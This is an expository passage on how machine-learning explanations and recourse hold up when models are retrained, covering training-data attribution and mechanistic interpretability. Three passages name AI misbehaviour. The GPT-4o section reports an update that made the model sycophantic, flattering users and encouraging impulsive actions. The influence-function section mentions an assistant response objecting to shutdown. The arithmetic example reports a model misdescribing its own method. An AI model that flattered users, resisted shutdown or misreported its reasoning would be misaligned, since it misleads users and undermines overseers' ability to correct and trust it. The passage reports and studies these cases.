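Ozechi also followed the original forest without retraining it. Between the first and last windows, the effect of replacing its own top five features fell by 9.1%. Part of this fall may be harmless, because the forest's scores came to depend on slightly more features, which leaves less for any five to explain. The forest also got worse at detecting fraud over the same period, as its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A company that watched only accuracy would have had some warning in this case, but Ozechi argues that fidelity needs separate monitoring because the two might not change together elsewhere.

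The study covers one data set, one kind of detector and one explanation method, so the figure of 72 to 77% may not apply to a bank's loan model. Ozechi advises producing new explanations after every update, which is sensible whatever the exact figure, since post-hoc explanations take little computation to produce.

### Retraining can break recourse

A new explanation does not help an applicant who has already spent a year acting on the old one. In the GAM from the previous section, the refused applicant had a total of 1.6 and needed about 1.74 to reach the bank's 85% cutoff. Suppose the bank says that a higher income would add the missing 0.14, and the applicant finds a better-paid job. If retraining has meanwhile lowered the starting value from 2.0 to 1.9, the new total is 1.64, which gives a repayment probability of 84%, and the bank refuses the loan again.

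Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, studied how often this happens. They began with a simple mathematical case. A linear model separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary, and each recourse takes a person some distance *l* past it. Suppose retraining makes approval harder by moving the boundary a distance δ without tilting it. Every recourse with *l* smaller than δ then fails. If the search for a recourse is equally likely to stop at each step beyond the boundary, the distances follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ, and the probability of failure is

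∫₀^δ ρe^(−ρ*l*) d*l* = 1 − e^(−ρδ).

With ρ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the failure rate is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If recourses went twice as far past the boundary on average, ρ would be 0.5 and the failure rate would drop to 22%.

The assumption about where the search stops is questionable. A search that finds the smallest possible change stops right at the decision boundary, so even the slightest tightening of that boundary makes every recourse fail. But this strengthens the main conclusion that the smaller the change a recourse requires, the more likely retraining is to break it. Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable because the usual methods look for the smallest change that works.

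Rawal and colleagues tried two standard methods on real data. For each kind of model, they trained one version on an initial data set and found recourses for the people it had turned down. They then trained a second version on a changed data set and counted how many of those recourses it rejected. The bail data came from 1978 and 1980, and the German credit data came from before and after a correction of errors. The school data came from Jordan and Kuwait, so that comparison shows what happens when a model is used in another country.

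| Model | Bail: recourses that failed | German credit: recourses that failed | Schools: recourses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6–98.3% | 3.9–7.8% | 66.0–76.6% |
| Random forest | 0.1–0.7% | 35.0–36.8% | 76.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0–0.5% | 8.0–23.7% | 57.1% |
| Larger neural network | 0–0.1% | 0% | 30.3% |

(Each range covers the two methods. For the last three models, one method found no recourses at all in the school data.)

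Logistic regression was the easiest of these models to read, but in the bail data it was by far the least stable. Anyone could have seen which coefficients had changed between 1978 and 1980, but that would not have helped the people whose recourse had failed. In the German credit data, however, logistic regression was more stable than either kind of tree model. Readability therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether recourse will still work after an update.

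A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether its recourses will still work after an update. The logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate before the update and 95.4% after it, yet almost none of its recourses still worked. A small neural network was about 99% accurate in both years, but 19% or 91% of its recourses failed, depending on the method.

Rawal and colleagues also tested a method that accounts for cause and effect, such as how changing one feature alters others. They could use it only on the German credit data because they had a causal model for it. None of the method's recourses failed for logistic regression, but 96% failed for the random forest. Even a recourse that gets cause and effect right can therefore fail when the bank's model changes.

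### Robust recourse

One remedy is to ask for a larger change, so that the applicant still passes if the boundary moves a little. In the GAM example, the applicant needs to gain 0.14 to pass today, but 0.24 to pass if the starting value later drops by 0.1. The safer recourse therefore requires a gain about 70% larger.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this idea into a method called ROAR. It searches for the new input *x*″ that solves

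min over *x*″, max over δ in Δ: loss(*M*_δ(*x*″)) + λ*c*(*x*, *x*″).

Here *M*_δ is the model after its parameters have changed by δ, and Δ is the set of changes that the bank considers plausible. The loss is large when the changed model refuses the applicant, *c* is the cost of moving from the applicant's real features *x* to *x*″, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The program alternates between finding the plausible change that most damages the current recourse and adjusting the recourse to withstand that change.

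The results below are for logistic regression. The cost is the total change across all features, with numerical features scaled by how much they vary.

| Data | Still valid after retraining, standard methods | Still valid, ROAR | Cost, standard methods | Cost, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business loans | 16–31% | 98% | 1.50–3.57 | 3.14 |
| German credit | 53–54% | 94% | 0.85–1.02 | 3.13 |
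| Portuguese schools | 29–43% | 67% | 5.29–8.37 | 10.88 |

ROAR's recourses remained valid much more often than those from the standard methods, but on the German credit data they required at least three times as much change from the applicant. On the small-business loans, ROAR's recourses required less change than those from one of the standard methods and about twice as much as those from the other.

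Both studies used the German credit data, the same correction and the same two standard methods. Rawal and colleagues found that under 8% of the recourses from logistic regression failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found that about 46% did. Failure rates evidently depend heavily on details of the set-up, so neither figure is a good forecast for a real lender.

ROAR is also less reliable for black boxes. For a neural network, it uses LIME to build a linear approximation, then finds a recourse for that approximation. On the German credit data, only 78% of these recourses worked on the original network, so the other applicants would have followed wrong advice even before any retraining.

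How much extra effort robust recourse requires depends on which model changes count as plausible. Earlier work on optimal robust recourse let every parameter move by the maximum amount at once, in the worst direction. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) considers more restricted changes and provides an algorithm that finds the robust recourse requiring the least effort for linear models and closely related ones such as logistic regression.

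Robust recourse requires the applicant to do extra work to allow for a change that the bank chooses to make. The bank could instead keep the old version and promise to use it for a set period, say a year, for anyone who follows its advice and reapplies. The bank would lose a little accuracy on those loans, but the applicant would not have to do more than the old version required.

### When people ask for their data back

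Data protection law may not allow the bank to keep the old version. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data deleted, often called the right to be forgotten. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) cites legal scholars who argue that continuing to use a model that relies on deleted data could be illegal. If they are right, the bank would have to update the model, which could invalidate the recourse it had given to other people.

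Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the deletions from the training data that would invalidate the most recourses. Their data included 21,790 American law students. The model predicted first-year grades, and the recourses were meant to raise a student's prediction to the median. For linear models, deleting about five well-chosen people invalidated as many as 95% of the recourses. For a model that behaves like a very wide neural network, it took about nine. The people whose deletion mattered most had unusual features and outcomes that the model fitted badly.

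These are worst cases, and deleting people at random did far less damage. A bank would be unlikely to receive deletion requests from exactly the five customers whose removal does the most damage. Five people among thousands can matter, probably because the recourses brought students almost exactly to the median, where a tiny change in the model is enough to reverse the result.

If so, a small safety margin should fix most of the problem, and *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives some reason to think it does. Their method looks for the least demanding recourse that survives *any* *k* deletions from *n* training examples. There are about 8 trillion ways to remove 5 people from 1,000, so checking them all is impractical. The method estimates how much each single deletion would lower the applicant's score and adds up the *k* worst.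 For linear models and some others, they prove that the extra effort required of the applicant grows at most in proportion to *k*/*n*, which is small when few people ask for deletion. The conflict between the two rights therefore looks manageable for models like these, although Pawelczyk and colleagues had suggested it might be fundamental.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

Instead of explaining the old model and the new one separately, a bank could explain what changed between them. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, do this by subtraction. If φ_A(*x*) is a feature's attribution for case *x* under the old version and φ_B(*x*) is its attribution under the new one, the change is

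Δφ(*x*) = φ_B(*x*) − φ_A(*x*).

Each feature's attribution was how far the model's score dropped when that feature was replaced with a typical value. Forty-five comparisons covered five kinds of model on three small data sets. Some changes were cosmetic, such as a different search procedure for finding the same nearest neighbours, and these left the ten most important features identical. Other changes altered the kind of pattern a model could learn. When one model was given a different way of measuring the similarity between cases, the total change in attributions tracked the change in the model's output almost perfectly across cases, with a correlation of 0.998.

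Subtraction therefore takes little computation and can separate trivial updates from ones that deserve a closer look. But all these comparisons were between models with different settings trained on the same data, so they don't show how well the method describes retraining after drift. Part of any difference may also be noise from the random seed, as Caraker and colleagues found for feature rankings.

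The method also misses any change that isn't reflected in the attributions it subtracts. If the bank replaced Model 1, which requires both a steady job and no recent default, with Model 2, which adds points for each, SHAP's attributions for an applicant with both features would not change. Switching off one feature at a time does reveal the update, because the score drops by 1 under Model 1 and by 0.75 under Model 2.

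### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most public example of an update that went wrong is a change to GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

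By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly without changing any parameters. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without understanding the fault because it had kept the old model.

Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in such updates, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes related to the chatbot's memory of users, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which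 had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks may have favoured agreeable answers.

OpenAI could list the changes in the update, but its account of how they had caused the behaviour was only an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. With a faulty rule base, an engineer could have traced a bad answer to the rules that produced it. To isolate the cause by experiment, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without some of the changes, and testing every combination of just three of them would take eight versions.

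OpenAI could say much more about why its checks had failed. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems. OpenAI also admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to describe the known limitations of future updates.

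Willison (2025), a software developer, had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison seems apt, because the second statement thoroughly recorded what people did and when, and gave a plausible but untested account of what had happened inside the model.

### Predetermined change control plans

OpenAI explained its update after it had caused harm. US regulators let medical device manufacturers document future updates in advance. A significant change to an approved device has traditionally needed a new application, which discourages companies from improving learned models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises these devices, sets out an alternative in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes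 along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how it will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The guidance also covers version control and recommends that manufacturers link each planned change to the part of the protocol that governs it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan must state how often updates will occur, whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will get the same one. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer must tell users about them. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, which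 is not binding, in August 2025.

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had such a plan.

One of the first published examples is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version. The makers made only one change, which the plan allowed: they added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

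The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had kept out of training. The plan required evidence that the new version was not worse by more than 10 percentage points. The new version detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for the old version, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the patients without it, compared with 86.6%. These gains are small enough to be chance, but the test ruled out a loss of 10 points. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, so it is reassuring that the company set this margin in advance.

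Readers of this record can learn what changed, why the company expected it to help, and how the two versions compared. But the versions gave different answers for about 10 of the 300 patients, and the published comparison does not explain why. The model's design details are proprietary, and the plan required the company to show that the update performed well enough, but not to explain individual diagnoses.

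## Can a decision be traced to the training examples behind it?

Another way to explain a single decision is to look for the training examples behind it. If the second bank could name the past loans that pushed the applicant's score below the cutoff, the applicant could check whether those borrowers were comparable to them. Researchers call this training-data attribution, because it divides responsibility for an output among training examples instead of features.

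A decision is hard to trace mainly because almost every training loan contributes a little to it. Gradient descent adjusts the same parameters for one example after another, so no parameter's value comes from a single loan.

### Removing an example and retraining

The ideal test is to remove one loan from the training data, train the model again on the rest, and score the applicant with the new version. If the score rises from 0.83 to 0.86, the bank would have approved the applicant had that loan not been in its data. Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining. The bank would have to train 100,000 models to rank all 100,000 of its past loans this way. Even checking a few groups of examples takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions by retraining.

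Chance also affects the result, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Retraining on exactly the same loans might move the applicant's score by 0.01, which would hide the effect of a loan that changes it by only 0.001. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore separate the question of how models trained without the loan would behave on average from the question of how this particular model would have turned out without it, given the same starting parameters and order of examples. A bank explaining a past refusal needs an answer to the second question.

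Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the effect of a group of examples. If two past loans are nearly identical, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, even if removing both would reverse the decision.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique from the 1970s that estimates the result of removing an example without retraining. Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the error on example *z* when the parameters are θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise *R*(θ), the average error over all *n* examples. Instead of deleting *z* outright, we give it a small extra weight ε and minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

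∇*R*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0.

At the old minimum, ∇*R* was zero. If the parameters move a short distance Δ from there, ∇*R* becomes approximately *H*Δ, where *H* is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. Substituting this and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Each example originally has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test case's error gives the influence formula:

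change in test error ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

The last factor, the training example's gradient, measures how strongly that example pushes on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model fits well and large for an outlier. The inverse curvature matrix converts this push into a change in the parameters. If changing a parameter would raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature is high and the parameter barely moves. The first factor measures how much the test case's error depends on the parameters that moved.

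Suppose a bank predicts repayment times by averaging five past loans, which took 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28 months. The average is 16. With an error of ½(*x* − θ)², a loan's gradient is θ − *x* and the curvature is 1. The 28-month loan has a gradient of 16 − 28 = −12, so the formula gives an estimated change in the average of −12/5, or −2.4 months, if that loan is removed. The other four loans average 13, so the true change is −3. The estimate is a fifth too small because it divides by five when only four loans remain. With 100,000 loans, the shortfall would be one part in 100,000. The 16-month loan has a gradient of zero, and removing it leaves the average at 16.

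Koh and Liang showed how a few training examples can dominate a prediction. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten in the original data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking children. But when the researchers calculated how much each training example influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. This was probably because so few patients determined that feature's coefficient that each had a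 large effect on it.

### Early tests on neural networks

The derivation assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, and Koh and Liang's estimates for it closely matched the results of actual retraining. Their small neural network, with 2,616 parameters, did not meet them, but the estimates for its 100 most influential examples still correlated at 0.86 with the results of retraining.

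Influence functions did much worse on larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), the correlation on a handwritten-digit task was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.83 for one with 44,000, and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both photographs tested. Training settings also mattered. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, dropping the penalty on large parameters cut the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

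The ImageNet result is partly due to a flaw in the measure used. Removing one of 1.2 million images can hardly change the network, but two more passes through the complete training set changed the error on one test photograph by 0.679, which is large enough to hide any effect of the missing image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch mainly to three causes:

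- A large network has many equally good minima, so retraining from scratch can end at a different one.
- The curvature matrix may have no inverse. Programs get round this by adding a constant to its diagonal, which in effect keeps the new parameters close to the old.
- Engineers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

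The straight-line approximation and the numerical shortcuts for inverting the matrix mattered far less. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead give good estimates of how the model would change if one example counted for less while the parameters and the other predictions stayed close to their present values. These estimates are useful for spotting a suspicious example, but an applicant can't use them to learn whether the bank would have approved the loan if its model had been trained without that example.

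### Influence in language models

A network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, so programs for large models never construct the full matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied a compact approximation, which treats each layer separately, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining such models to check the estimates would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used models of up to 810 million parameters and compared their estimates with the narrower quantity that Bae and colleagues had defined. It is therefore unknown how well the estimates for the largest model would match retraining.

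The estimates suggest that influence is spread across many training passages. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. No passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight responses plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the response about 2.7 times as likely. A particular response of several dozen words is so improbable to begin with that no single passage could account for it.

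Influential passages also don't have to resemble the response. In one response, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only had words in common with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

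Striking examples like this don't show that the rankings are right. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on smaller language models. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They then took test sentences that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had been withheld from the second.

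| What the test sentence depended on | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (but not "There are all cars") | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (but not "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, such as which country a city is the capital of | 35% |

An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on the second pattern but did worse than the best influence method on the other two rows. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things each fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

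Not all of these misses are errors. A model may answer "France" partly because it has seen the word so often. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Such sentences contribute something, but the list often doesn't show where the model learned a fact.

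### Predicting what happens when data is removed

The most accurate results so far come from following the whole training process instead of relying on the curvature at its end. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step and calculates how a small change in an example's weight at that step would have affected the final output. It does not assume that training reached a minimum.

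To test it, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and repeated this for many different subsets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller data set), the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. This shows that the effect of removing some of a neural network's training data is predictable, which the earlier failures had put in doubt.

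For each test case, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is reasonable for explaining one disputed loan decision but not every refusal. Its predictions get worse as the share of removed data grows towards 20%. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in an example's weight. Many standard procedures do not, so engineers may have to adjust them before training. The Gemma test covered only the fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text the model was first trained on.

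Other researchers have focused on speed. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store a compressed gradient for each training example and reuse it for every query. On a small language model with 233,000 training examples, their method processed 1,000 queries in 7 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for a previous method. They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. However, it still approximates the curvature, so MAGIC's accuracy does not carry over to it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models only weakly matched the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call identifying the data that most influenced an output a fundamental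 open problem.

### OLMoTrace

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the words of the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *OLMoTrace*, for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per response.

OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the user could open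 a training document containing the same words and check its source.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the model to produce them. If the developers deleted that document and retrained, OLMo would probably write the same sentence, because many other pages report the same fact. When a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the system shows ten at random, and nothing suggests that those ten mattered more than the rest. The model could also have assembled a phrase from common words without learning it from any document that contains it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

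A missing match doesn't rule out a source either. The Hal passage shared few words with the response it influenced. Copied code can also be hard to match, because its variables may have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that each renamed variable interrupts the match. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the remaining fragments were short enough to occur in many documents, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

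### Mislabelled data and disputed credit

Influence estimates are most useful when somebody can easily check each result. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or legitimate and reversed 10% of the labels. They estimated how much the error on each email would rise if the model had not trained on that email. A high value suggests that the label conflicts with the rest of the data. Checking the emails with the highest values first uncovered the reversed labels faster than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst. The estimates only had to put suspicious emails near the top, because a false alarm only meant briefly checking a correct label.

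Deciding who deserves payment or blame for an output is much harder, because a quick check cannot undo the consequences of a wrong ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation or blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim.

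Even a perfect ranking would do little to help the refused applicant. If the bank found that 500 past loans had together lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.83, the applicant would still not know what to change.

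## Can a neural network's reasoning be read from its internals or its own words?

Influential training examples and feature attributions both leave out how a network gets from an application to a decision. Some researchers look for the missing steps in the network's internal numbers. Others look in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This reasoning is much easier to read, but it may not be how the model reached the answer.

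### Circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network, as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform one task. They begin with parts that respond to something recognisable. For example, in a network that writes computer code, they might find a neuron that is active whenever a quotation is open, and suspect that the network uses it to determine when to close the quotation.

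The neuron's activity might accompany the decision without affecting it, so the researchers test its effect with an ablation. They hold the neuron's output at its average value, which removes the information it carried, and run the network again. If the network stops closing quotations but otherwise works as before, it needs that neuron for the task. They can also ablate everything outside the suspected circuit. If the network still closes quotations, the circuit is enough by itself. Researchers can also insert a value recorded from a different input and check that the output changes to match.

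LIME and SHAP also rerun the model with changes, but only to the input, so they can't show what happens between the input and the output.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case of a nearly complete trace is a small network that learned one kind of arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

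The network had learned to add by rotating. It represents a number *a* as a point on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. To add *b*, it combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

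One circle would not be reliable enough. With *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed formulas that each used just one of the five circles. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, but removing everything except the five lowered the error by 70%.

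The trace shows that the network is right about pairs it never saw because the same rotations work for every pair. It also revealed gradual progress that test accuracy had hidden. The network first memorised its training pairs, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes the circle method gradually took shape, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped to nearly 100% only later, when a penalty on large parameters had removed most of what the network had memorised. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

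The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its results do not necessarily hold even for similar networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that different training settings lead networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

Multiplication modulo a prime number also seemed to produce a less readable method, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been analysing it in the wrong terms. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4, a network can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1, the right answer. Once the researchers described each number by its exponent, they found that the network was adding on circles again. In both cases they could use centuries of mathematics to guess what the network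 might be doing, but nobody has a comparable theory of who repays loans.

### Attribution graphs

Two years later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company had released in October 2024. They expected its neurons to be hard to label, partly because of superposition, so they trained 30 million substitute units to reproduce the neurons' work with only a few units active at a time. Many of these units respond to a single concept, such as Texas, and people can label them by reading the passages that activate them.

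*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active unit affects the others and the output, and discards the weak links. Researchers then group related units by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the prompt and one token of the answer.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

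Another example involves medical diagnosis, as MYCIN did. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision. The graph showed that units for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, led to this choice, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, an alternative diagnosis that was also active in the graph. Like MYCIN's answer to WHY, the graph links a question to the hypothesis it would test. But the graph leaves out many units that were active at the same time, whereas MYCIN listed every condition in its rule.

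### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a graph with the model's own account of what it had done. To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the last digit using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph contained no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters reduced its error. Its explanation can therefore describe a valid way to add that the model doesn't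 use.

The last-digit units were also active in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, they helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the "6 plus 9" units with "9 plus 9" units changed the prediction to 1998. A reader could not have inferred this wider use from the model's description of carrying the one.

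Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the published cases are a biased sample. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute units reproduce the original neurons imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the remaining error. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. Some interventions worked only when the researchers pushed units far beyond their normal range, which suggests the graphs missed other routes to the same output. If the success rate were similar for loan decisions, a bank could give a useful but incomplete trace for about one refusal in four.

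### Networks trained to be traceable

Weight-sparse transformers, in which most parameters are zero, can be studied without substitute units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from researchers at OpenAI, describes several circuits in full. In the sparsest of these networks, about one parameter in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

One circuit determines whether the network ends quoted text in a Python program with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the point where the quotation must end. The circuit has nine connections and does the task almost perfectly. Ablations confirmed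 that the network needs such circuits and that the circuits work without the rest of the network.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra items dilute the average. It did, as did ordinary networks of similar capability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is good evidence for an explanation, and a list of feature attributions would be unlikely to have suggested it.

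Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar capability. The researchers think such networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even the circuits they chose because they looked simple took about a day each to interpret. These results measure the trade-off between capability and readability for only one training method, which the researchers expect to make more efficient.

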